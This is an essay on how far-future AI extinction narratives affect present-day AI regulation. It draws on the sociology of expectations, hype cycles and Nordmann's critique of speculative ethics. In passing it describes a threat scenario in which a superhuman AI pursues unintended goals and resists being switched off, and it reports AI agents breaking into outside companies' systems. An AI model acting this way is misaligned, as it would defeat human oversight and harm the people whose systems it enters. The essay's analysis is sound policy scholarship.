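# How far-future AI narratives shape what regulators choose to govern now

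## The dispute and what would settle it

Far-future AI narratives are public accounts of what advanced AI will one day do to humanity. The best known is the extinction narrative, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity unless someone acts. People who study or make AI policy disagree about how such accounts change the rules governments write now.

In the week of 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Among the critics, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already doing more ordinary harm. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional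 Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the government already had tools, and asked, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?"

### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they harm each one, and kept the term for those that are both global and beyond recovery. A worldwide recession or a conventional world war doesn't qualify, because humanity could recover from either. A later wording, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) quotes, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", so somebody has to judge which futures are desirable. In public argument about AI, people mostly skip that question and use the term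 to mean extinction.

Bostrom also argued that a risk counts as real if the bad outcome had some chance of happening given what people knew at the time, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. His example is the fear that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He added that trial and error cannot work, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. A regulator who accepts both points has to act before any damage occurs, relying on estimates and stories about the future.

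*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of story about AI. In one, people use AI to make something like a new pathogen. In the other, a system far more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not intend and resists their attempts to switch it off.

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, chatbots that are unsafe for children, and lost jobs. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States have used to score defendants' risk before sentencing, despite concerns about racial bias. It also cites Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from social media to build a face-recognition tool. American police had run nearly a million searches on it by 2023.

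Present and future harms overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, treats cyberattacks as a risk at the frontier of AI, but criminals already use AI to carry them out.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use a compute threshold instead, which covers models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

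### What a regulator chooses

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls them all "AI legislation", whether they concern deepfakes, biased decision systems or rogue AI. They propose asking which harm each bill addresses and which actor it binds. The actors form a chain from chip makers and cloud companies, through model developers, to the businesses that deploy a model, the platforms that carry its output and the people who use it. Rules near the start of the chain are less targeted, because limits on chips or training affect good and bad uses alike.

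Then comes the instrument:

- A ban forbids a product or a use. Nearly all American states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.
- A licence makes a company get permission before it releases or uses a system.
- An audit sends in outsiders to check whether the company's precautions are adequate.
- Disclosure obliges the company to publish its safety plans and test results, or to report accidents.
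- Liability makes the company pay afterwards. Clearview AI agreed to a $50 million settlement after people sued it under state privacy laws.

Enforcement also needs funding. Money, expert staff and committee time are all limited, and much of the dispute depends on how limited they are. In September 2026 one senior House Democrat told Solender that it "would be a waste" for staff to study AI at length if a special committee could do the work for them.

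Regulators who fear extinction tend to focus on the developers of frontier models and to act before release. Those concerned about discrimination in hiring focus on the employers who use the software, often through remedies after the fact. A government can do both, and the dispute is about whether governments do so in practice.

### The warnings since 2014

- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*. The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk calls AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat.
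- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement of one sentence, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Heads of the leading AI companies sign it beside academics and politicians.
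- July 2026: More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories call for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.
- September 2026: On the 3rd, five state legislators who wrote the strictest American AI laws ask the companies to slow down, in a statement by Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. Coxon's resignation follows within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, backs Coxon and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

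Such percentages had circulated for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Musk, and 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The figures do not measure the same thing. Amodei's was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, and people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent to mean that they are very uncertain.

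### Three claims

Crowding out is the claim that attention to extinction reduces the regulation of present-day harms below what it would otherwise be.

Enabling is the claim that attention to extinction produces regulation, including regulation useful against present-day harms, that would otherwise not exist.

Entrenchment is the claim that rules justified by extinction strengthen the companies that already lead.

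If crowding out happens, bills should lose sections on hiring software or face recognition as they gain sections on catastrophe, and hearings, staff and money should shift the same way. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, warns that fear of future harms can distract from what governments could do today. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes the same charge. Whether crowding out is bad is a separate question, since a convinced longtermist could agree that it occurs and approve of it. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns, so that lowering the chance of extinction counts for more than, for example, building a hospital.

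If warnings about far-future AI enable regulation, one would expect stalled bills to move after a warning, sponsors to cite it, and similar governments that heard little of it to pass nothing comparable. For the warnings to help with present-day harms too, a law on catastrophe must also create reporting duties, inspectors or powers that apply to ordinary fraud or discrimination. SB 53 shows that such a law may not do this, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm to one victim of a deepfake.

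In the market, the signs of entrenchment would be compliance costs that are proportionally higher for small rivals than for the leaders, or a licence that most companies could not obtain. In the drafting, the sign would be the leaders winning a mild rule in place of a strict one. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways in which talk of existential risk is said to serve companies, which are that it advertises how powerful the product is, attracts investment, and lets executives appear to call for regulation while "lesser" technologies escape it. Only the last of these is about rules, since the others could be true in a country that never passed an AI law.

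A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of entrenchment, since its managers may believe the warning behind the rule. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that they do, because the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. This argument addresses only motive. Entrenchment can result from regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, but a sincere warning can also lead to a rule that only the largest firms can afford to obey.

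All three claims can be true together. One example is the draft Great American AI Act, which Bullock (2026) analysed in *Congress Should Do Something*. The draft would require frontier companies to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits, and would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. In exchange, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. If Congress would never have created the audits without fear of catastrophe, the enabling claim is right. If that fear also helped the three-year block become law, and the block removed state protections against present-day harms, there would be crowding out as well. Bullock finds no consensus on which state laws the draft would block. If the audits burdened newcomers most, they would also cause entrenchment.

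The claims do conflict when narrowed to a single harm, place and period, because attention to extinction must then have either increased the amount of regulation, reduced it or left it unchanged.

### The policy that nobody observes

The extinction narrative's effect on the regulation of present-day harms is the difference between what a government adopted and what it would have adopted had nobody told the narrative. Crowding out means that the government adopted less of this regulation than it otherwise would have, and enabling, as far as present-day harms go, means that it adopted more. What the government adopted is on record, but what it would have adopted is a counterfactual and cannot be looked up.

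Suppose a country passed 150 laws on present-day harms last year. If it would have passed 200 without extinction talk, the talk prevented 50 laws, but if it would have passed only 100, the talk led to 50 more. Neither the number of laws passed nor a rise in that number from year to year shows which happened.

This limits the most careful reply so far to the crowding-out claim. Swoboda and colleagues broke the claim into parts and asked of each supposed effect whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found that attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown, and judged the claim largely unsupported. Steady attention refutes the cruder version, in which governments forget about present-day harms, but attention might still have grown faster without the extinction talk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute,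 which published the 2023 pause letter. Their point about causes is stronger. They argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI, and that it also fed worry about extinction.

Experiments can supply a counterfactual only for individuals, because researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to hear a warning or not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to existential-risk narratives became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. That counts against the idea that these narratives distract individuals. But a legislature has limited time and money, so its members can care about every issue and still act only on their top priorities.

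The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier. A critic will see this as a clear case of crowding out. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a division of labour with a new United Nations scientific panel and other bodies that consider those broader concerns. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether the other bodies address the omitted topics, and whether governments listen to them as closely as they listen to the report.

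That leaves comparisons between governments that heard the warnings and governments that mostly did not, between early and late drafts of one law, and between the months before and after a warning. All of these can mislead. For instance, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) notes that Coxon's warning came after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. A legislator who called for new rules that week may therefore have been reacting to the break-ins.

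### Four questions for every case

1. Which future did people invoke, and who invoked it? Extinction is only one candidate. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the Great American AI Act, gave as her reason the hacking ability of an Anthropic model. Others invoke a race narrative, in which the country that leads in AI gains lasting power or wealth and delay is the danger.
2. What rule resulted? The answer should name the harm, the actor, the instrument and the budget, and say whether the rule binds anyone. A speech or a proposed bill is evidence of attention and nothing more.
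3. What happened to rules on present-day harms in the same period? The best evidence comes from the same legislature or agency, where the two kinds of rule compete for the same people and hours.
4. What else could explain the outcome? An election, a lobbying campaign, a court ruling, a new product or an accident may have produced the same rule, or killed it, without any help from the narrative. Jay Obernolte, the other sponsor of the Great American AI Act, had wanted to override state AI laws since at least the summer of 2025, so the draft's block on state law needs no extinction warning to explain it.

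## How expectations about a technology steer what people do now

Crowding out, enabling and entrenchment can happen only if an account of the future can change what officials do before that future arrives. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how this happens. Its researchers have worked mainly on biotechnology, new materials and energy, and mostly on hopeful promises rather than expectations of catastrophe, which raise problems of their own.

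### Expectations, forecasts and imaginaries

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". Such expectations exist now, in speeches, grant applications and government plans, so researchers can collect and date them. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) lists where researchers usually look for them, including news articles, editorials, vision reports and technological roadmaps. It also quotes Borup and colleagues' phrase "wishful enactments of a desired future". That wording fits promises better than fears, but *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, on do-it-yourself biology, counts concerns as expectations too, because promises and concerns both rest on a judgement about what is desirable.

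Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, adds that expectations are shared by a group rather than held privately by one engineer. Over time, people treat them as obvious and stop asking for reasons to believe them.

The same statement about the future can be both a forecast and an expectation. People judge a forecast by its accuracy, so they have to wait for the date. A sociologist who studies the statement as an expectation asks who repeated it and what they did as a result. If an engineer tells a ministry that a new machine will work within ten years, nobody can check the forecast for ten years, but the ministry may pay for a laboratory this spring. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this shift as one from "looking into the future to looking at the future".

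A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held and institutionally backed vision of a future reached through technology. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who were interested in how such visions become stable across institutions and publics. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the idea to essays about advanced AI. It treats imaginaries and expectations as complementary, with expectations being the specific claims that build and sustain the shared vision. For example, Alvial-Palavicino describes the "hydrogen economy" as a broad vision of clean and sustainable energy, within which people hold narrower expectations about particular technologies, institutions or groups. A narrow expectation, such as one about the price of a fuel cell, can fail while the vision survives.

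Researchers call expectations performative, meaning that voicing them changes the situation they describe. A well-known case is Moore's law, the expectation that computers will keep getting more powerful while computing gets cheaper. Alvial-Palavicino writes that the ITRS, an association of semiconductor companies and researchers, made yearly forecasts and organised the industry's work around them. Companies helped to keep the law true by planning for it. But this is an extreme case, which needed a highly coordinated network of firms that depended on one another. Most expectations lack such a network, and most do not come true.

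### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises into requirements. Later writers call this the promise-requirement cycle. It has five steps:

1. Somebody voices a promise. At this stage it is vague, and Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, speak of "diffuse pictures about possible worlds".
2. Others accept it. They may believe it, or they may only fear that a rival will get there first.
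3. They put it on a shared agenda, such as a company's research plan or a ministry's list of priorities.
4. The promise becomes a requirement. Researchers now have to deliver it, sponsors have to support it, and somebody has to work out which functions the technology must perform.
5. Sponsors give the work a protected space, meaning money and time during which they do not demand a finished product.

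Work in the protected space leads to new promises, and the cycle starts again. Borup and Konrad note that repeating the cycle may close the gap between the promise and the actual technology, but does not always do so.

Van Lente followed the process at three scales. The smallest was one research project at the company AKZO, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. The middle one was membrane technology in the Netherlands, which he also studied with Arie Rip. The largest was the general Western faith in technology, which he illustrated with the worldwide race for high-definition television.

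Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. People use them to take salt out of seawater and to clean patients' blood. In Van Lente's analysis, the field grew as a community formed around what membranes might one day do. In such a field, the cycle would run roughly as follows. Someone promises that membranes in general have a great industrial future, which is a much larger claim than that one filter works. Firms, university chemists and officials accept the promise, each for their own reasons. "Membrane technology" then appears as a heading in research plans, and a chemist who used to work on one filter can apply for money under it. The heading creates obligations, because a programme needs projects and a project needs targets, such as how much salt a membrane must remove and how long it must last. Money and time follow, and soon some people's jobs depend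 on the field, which gives them good reason to make the next promise.

Once people accept a promise about a technology, it also creates roles for others who had no part in making it. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) describes a network of mutual obligations among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators. Van Lente and Rip, quoted by Alvial-Palavicino, called expectations "prospective structures to be filled by agency". Like an organisation chart with empty boxes, an expectation defines positions before anyone fills them, though it is less durable than an organisation. A regulator can therefore inherit a duty to prepare for a technology it never believed in. Once the subject is on the agenda and has a budget, an official who does nothing about it has to explain why.

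### Old promises in arguments about new ones

People who argue about a new technology often bring up an old one. Brown and Michael studied this through xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They used documents going back two decades or more, interviews with people in research, policy and surgery, and focus groups with the public.

In the early 1990s, new techniques for altering animals' genes revived hopes that human bodies would accept pig organs. One British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. About a decade later, the people Brown and Michael interviewed looked back on that optimism as rather naive. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everybody would have a pig heart put in at fifty.

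Brown and Michael call recalling such past futures "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to argue about the future now "prospecting retrospects". Their respondents largely agreed about what had happened to xenotransplantation but drew opposite lessons for stem cells, which were then the new hope. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to move quickly, reasoning that putting a pig kidney into a human being had been "an unnatural thing to do". A researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, which had started much of the interest in cloning, thought stem cells would hit the same obstacles. The researcher blamed the pressure on scientists to exaggerate in order to raise money, which stem-cell scientists also faced.

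The surgeon blamed the failure on biology and the researcher blamed it on funding, and these explanations determined whether each expected it to happen again. The surgeon's explanation also helped build support for stem cells, while the researcher's made support harder to win. When regulators hear that people said the same about an earlier technology and were wrong, they therefore need to ask whether the cause of that failure is still present.

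Brown and Michael point out that in other people's accounts of innovation, people tend to revise their earlier expectations to fit what happened. Their own interviews have the same weakness. The respondents were recalling the early 1990s after the disappointment, and may have misremembered both the general enthusiasm and their own doubts.

### Hype and disappointment

Brown argues that promoters of a new technology almost have to exaggerate to win allies and investment, so disappointment usually follows when unforeseen problems appear. Borup and Konrad call this pattern a hype-disappointment cycle. Expectations strengthen for a while, then lose their power to coordinate people, often suddenly, and may later revive in the same or a changed form.

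Brown, drawing on van Lente, explains that the collapse can be sudden because of how promoters respond to doubt. As problems become more visible, promoters must defend the promise more strongly to keep their supporters, until the effort becomes too great. British xenotransplantation followed this course. The animal studies gave poor results, which became harder to cover with talk of limitless organs. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

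The people who raise expectations about a technology are often not the ones harmed when it fails. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in a company's share price, while investors, patients and public policymakers usually bear the later losses. In Iceland, the government pushed to let citizens buy shares in deCODE, the company commercialising the country's genetic register. Many Icelanders invested large amounts of their own money. After the company listed, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

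Inflated expectations can also loosen rules. Most regulators weigh a present risk against a future benefit, so an exaggerated benefit can justify a larger risk. In the mid to late 1990s, xenotransplantation experiments on primates were among the most severe that British law permitted. Brown reports that very optimistic expectations about future patients had served to justify these experiments. A member of the body that oversaw the field later complained that people often underplayed the harm to the animals and "grossly overestimated" the benefits.

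Expectations also affect funding. In 2003 the British Department of Health promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy research, and suggested that clinical licences might come within five to ten years. Critics called the plan too optimistic and said it distracted from basic health services, much like the complaint about AI extinction talk. Brown's account does not show whether basic services lost any money as a result.

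Consultancies sell simplified versions of this idea, the best known being the Gartner hype cycle, a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then falls. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine contrast consultancies, which use such models to judge how far a field has developed and when to invest in it, with researchers who study how expectations affect what people do. Brown and Michael find any account that moves from early optimism to later obstruction circular. An analyst who classifies a technology as young because hopes for it are high cannot then use its youth to explain those hopes.

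The episodes also vary in shape. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two periods of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, in the 1970s and around 2000. The visions matched the spirit of the time in both, but the social dynamics differed. A regulator who knows that a technology is "at the peak" of such a curve therefore knows little about when, or whether, enthusiasm will fall.

### The certainty trough, and where a regulator sits

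How sure people are about a technology depends partly on how close they are to the research. The people who do the experiments know how much can go wrong and are cautious. People far from the work may doubt it because they support a rival technique, or for moral, economic or political reasons. People in between, who use the results without having seen the failed attempts, are the most certain. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles, called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

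Brown and Michael found roughly this pattern in their interviews, but made two changes to it. First, scientists who are cautious in the laboratory often make confident claims when they are raising money. Brown and Michael explain this by treating researcher and entrepreneur as two roles one person can play, with the entrepreneur acting as a user of the researcher's results. Second, the trough narrows over time. As the problems with xenotransplantation came out, fewer and fewer people remained sure of it.

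Regulators mostly read other people's results, which puts them near the middle. The British xenotransplantation regulator, UKXIRA, partly fits this pattern. One member recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". That expectation affected who sat on the committee. It had a transplant surgeon because everybody was thinking of whole organs, but no neurologist or neurosurgeon, although scientists also hoped to treat Parkinson's disease with animal cells. The committee would have lacked the relevant expertise if the field had turned towards the brain.

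But UKXIRA's members differed in how close they were to the research. One member, the kidney surgeon who expected stem cells to move quickly, had experience of the immunology of xenotransplantation and, at least in hindsight, thought a prominent scientist had raised expectations too high. The surgeon was more confident about stem cells, where the surgeon was further from the research. A regulator's distance from the research therefore depends on the technology and on whom the agency employs. Hiring researchers should bring in some of the caution of people who do experiments. Relying on what companies publish should make an agency less cautious, because scientists speak as entrepreneurs there.

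Brown and Michael call their evidence a "small fieldwork snapshot", which is too little to show that regulators in general are overconfident. Nothing in the curve limits it to benefits, so people at middle distance could be too sure of a danger for the same reason that they are too sure of a benefit.

### Governance by expectations and governance of expectations

Regulators also help produce expectations. *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) distinguishes governance by expectations from governance of expectations. In the first, beliefs about the future steer research and policy, as when a ministry funds a field because of a market forecast. In the second, people and institutions shape those beliefs, for example by commissioning a foresight exercise, publishing a roadmap or warning the public not to expect too much. An official impact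 assessment can involve both, since it responds to existing expectations and gives other people new ones.

Konrad and Alvial Palavicino followed expectations about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, through science, policy and markets, each of which describes the future in its own way. Some kinds of scientific article describe the future, as forecasts and roadmaps do. They concluded that the hype was better described as a wave moving through time and between settings than as a single cycle. In *Evolving Patterns of Anticipatory Governance*, another summary of the study, they add that the wave linked these settings as it moved. If that is right, enthusiasm may already be fading among scientists when it reaches a ministry, and a single curve for the whole field would miss the delay.

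The director of the Graphene Flagship, a large European research programme, tried to manage expectations about graphene. In IEEE Spectrum's *Graphene Has a Place on the Hype Cycle, Says European Flagship Director*, the director says that graphene has probably passed its peak and that the programme hopes to "make this dip less dramatic". One reason for hope was that different uses of graphene would mature at different speeds. The director also showed the Gartner curve in presentations. This turned a chart meant to describe expectations into a tool for managing them, because an audience that expects a dip is less likely to take one as proof of failure.

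Any claim that a narrative influenced a regulator needs to distinguish between a regulator that reacted to the narrative and one that helped spread it for its own reasons, such as a larger budget. Borup and Konrad observed in 2004 that governments are the main producers of expectations in some fields, possibly including cleaner technology, while in others engineers produce them and try to persuade governments.

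### What would count against the theory

Researchers usually choose an expectation because many people paid attention to it, and then look back for its effects. Alvial-Palavicino accepts that, outside tightly organised cases such as Moore's law, performativity is visible only in hindsight. Selecting cases this way and judging them in hindsight makes it easy to overestimate how often expectations matter.

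The field has paid much less attention to promises that everybody ignored than to those that influenced people, so nobody can say what share of promises turn into requirements. The failures it has studied, including xenotransplantation, hydrogen and, in *Closure of a human tissue biobank*, a collection of human tissue that shut down, were failures of technologies and institutions. The expectation about pig organs, for example, still drew money and affected who sat on a regulator's committee. *Beyond the hype*, on AI and robots in healthcare, notes that much of the research has focused on optimistic futures, although some has examined low expectations.

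The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. If investment follows a promise, the promise was performative. If no investment follows, people were waiting for one another, and if the investment arrives and then disappears, it was a hype cycle. To make the theory testable, a researcher has to say in advance what should not happen. At least four observations would count against it in a particular case:

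- Most people accept a promise, but nobody takes on a duty or a budget because of it.
- Budgets and agendas change before the promise spreads, so that people are using it to justify a decision they had already made.
- Two governments hear very different promises about the same technology and respond in the same way.
- An outside event explains both the promise and the spending.

*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examined two areas of nanotechnology, organic and large-area electronics and drug delivery. Broad promises carried great weight in policy debates, but companies were reluctant to invest because the promises were open-ended and nobody had spelled out what buyers would want. The study argues that a broad "umbrella" promise has to work together with specific ones. Researchers can test whether open-ended promises discourage investment, provided that they decide which promises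 are open-ended before they look at who invested. Calling a promise open-ended because nobody invested would make the explanation circular. The study also suggests that policymakers may respond to vaguer promises than investors do.

The fourth possibility has some support from *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016), a long-term study of a technology for getting energy from plant matter. The study traced two cycles of hype and disappointment and a period of more gradual development. Expectations changed mainly in response to the wider context, and less in response to technical progress or earlier expectations. This fits poorly with the idea that promises lead to further promises. A rise in the price of oil, for example, could increase both hopes for biomass and spending on it, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the hopes caused the spending. But the finding is about what changes expectations,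 and doesn't show how people act once their expectations have changed.

Scholars respond partly by limiting their claims. Brown and Michael insist on separating representations of the future from actual events, and Alvial-Palavicino says that performativity does not require a technology to develop as people expected. Alvial-Palavicino also concedes that existing studies give only scattered accounts of how expectations produce their effects, and proposes looking more closely at how people make and share them. Prototypes, standards and procedures all leave evidence of these practices.

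For a law, this means looking for each link between the expectation and the rule. Somebody must have voiced the expectation, officials must have accepted it and put it on an agenda, and a duty must have followed, with money to carry it out. If the dates are in the wrong order, the explanation is doubtful. If every link is there, the expectation probably contributed to the law, but the government might have passed the law anyway.

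### Performative does not mean false

An expectation can be performative, meaning that it shapes what people do, and still be true. People can organise their work around a true statement as easily as around a false one. Research in the sociology of expectations examines how promises affect people's actions, and *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app as both an emerging technology* notes that the field makes no claims about a technology itself.

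Moore's law and the promise of pig organs were both performative. Companies planned around both, and a regulator also planned around pig organs. Moore's law held for decades, but the pig-organ transplants that some had expected in the 1990s did not arrive. Researchers could not have learned which prediction was right by studying who repeated it or made money from it. A critic who shows that a company benefits from a prediction has given a reason to check it carefully, but still has to check it. The same applies to warnings, which are harder to check because people who act on them may prevent the events that would have proved them right.

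A technology can still advance after expectations for it collapse. A Roslin researcher quoted in Brown and Michael's work thought the first phase of xenotransplantation was ending and asked whether there would be a second. In the 2020s, surgeons began transplanting organs from genetically modified pigs into living patients.

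## When the expected future is a catastrophe

Warnings, like promises, can set off the promise-requirement cycle and produce duties, budgets and committees. But warnings place the duties on different people than promises do, and it is harder to tell when a warning has failed.

### From threat to requirement

A warning usually contains the word "unless", as in the claim that AI will kill everyone unless governments act. It therefore includes a demand from the start and some indication of who should meet it, whereas with a promised benefit, people work out later who has to do what.

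Officials can accept a warning because they believe it, or because they would be blamed if they ignored it and it came true. Fear of blame grows with the size of the predicted harm, so a warning of catastrophe can reach an agenda even if few officials think the catastrophe is likely.

A warning of disaster places duties on different people than a promise does. A chemist who promises a better membrane has to produce one or lose the funding. Someone who warns of a disaster usually owes nothing more, but the regulator then has to prevent it and the developer has to show that the product is safe. AI is unusual because the developers' own staff issue many of the warnings. Nolan reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves. Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps by the companies to slow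 down and binding rules for all of them. Binding rules would make the government responsible for ensuring that a company that slows down is not overtaken by one that doesn't.

A threat also changes the protected space. It can justify money and time for research on prevention, much as a promise does for a product, but that research succeeds when nothing happens, which is an odd problem for its sponsor. A threat can also justify a moratorium, which protects the public from the technology while people study it. A third possibility, specific to AI, is that the danger can justify continued building. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. Officials who accept the extinction narrative could therefore fund safety research, order a pause or help the companies go faster.

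Disappointment is the hardest step to carry over to feared events. Everybody could see that surgeons were not routinely transplanting pig organs by the promised date. When a feared event doesn't happen, the precautions may have worked, the event may be late, or it may never have been coming. The first explanation is a reason to keep the precautions, and the third is a reason to drop them. An observer can rule out the first only by finding that nobody took precautions.

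Vague dates make this worse. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements by promoters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises set so far ahead that people can hardly check them now, which lets them hold attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype does. The paper is theoretical and draws on a selection of statements, so it shows how deep hype might work but not how common it is. It is mainly about promises, but a warning with no date would be hard to check for the same reason.

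Adding a date to a warning makes it less testable than one might expect if the warning is a probability. If one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, they put the chance of survival at 90 and 99.9 per cent. Surviving the decade would therefore shift the odds in favour of the second person's estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Events along the way are more informative if the two people would have expected them at very different rates.

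### Nordmann's argument against "if and then"

The best-known philosophical criticism of this kind of reasoning came from a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some ethicists were asking whether everyone would have a right to technologies that made people immortal or let machines read their minds. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected that such questions move from an "if" about a possible technology to a "then" about what needs attention now, and in doing so treat the merely possible technology as if it were on its way. Nordmann called this foreshortening the conditional.

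One of Nordmann's examples is research on ageing. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the foreshortened version, anybody who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, which leaves out the question of whether the research can succeed.

Writers often get from "if" to "then" by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let completely paralysed patients spell out words through electrodes. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling by concentration differs from transmitting thoughts, so no existing trend led from one to the other. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak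 into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann's distinction still holds, because these implants decode attempted speech and not thoughts in general, but the practical goal was much closer than his argument would lead one to expect.

Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating something he couldn't rule out as if it were as likely as not, and compared this to creationists demanding absolute proof of evolution. That criticism is too harsh, because the passage asks readers only to consider a possibility, which looks like good advice twenty years later.

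Three general objections underlie these examples. The first is that foreshortening depends on gullibility, because it presents remote possibilities as foresight. The second is that it wastes ethical concern, which Nordmann considered scarce. The third is that the questions it raises make no sense, because people cannot imagine being anything other than what they are and so have no standpoint from which to judge an enhanced human being. The third objection does not apply to extinction, because people can consider extinction without imagining a new kind of person.

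Nordmann accepted some reasoning about the distant future, such as reasoning about global warming, because it didn't assume a scientific breakthrough and because people had checked that the trend was real before deciding what to do. The warning that the Netherlands will flood if warming continues prompts people to ask whether warming is continuing now and whether they can stop it. As a practical test, Nordmann also proposed asking whether a scenario is used to justify research that somebody is already funding. If it is, critics can question that research without deciding how likely the scenario is.

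### Roache's reply and the cost of attention

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would go ahead without ethical guidance and ethicists would have to leave out some of the most important ethical projects. In Roache's view, people should put their effort where it does the most good, whether or not the problem is current. Roache added that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

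Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this kind of argument leaves out what ethicists could be studying instead. An ethicist who spends a month on mind-reading devices cannot spend it on deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. They also gave the example of remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals but had received relatively little attention.

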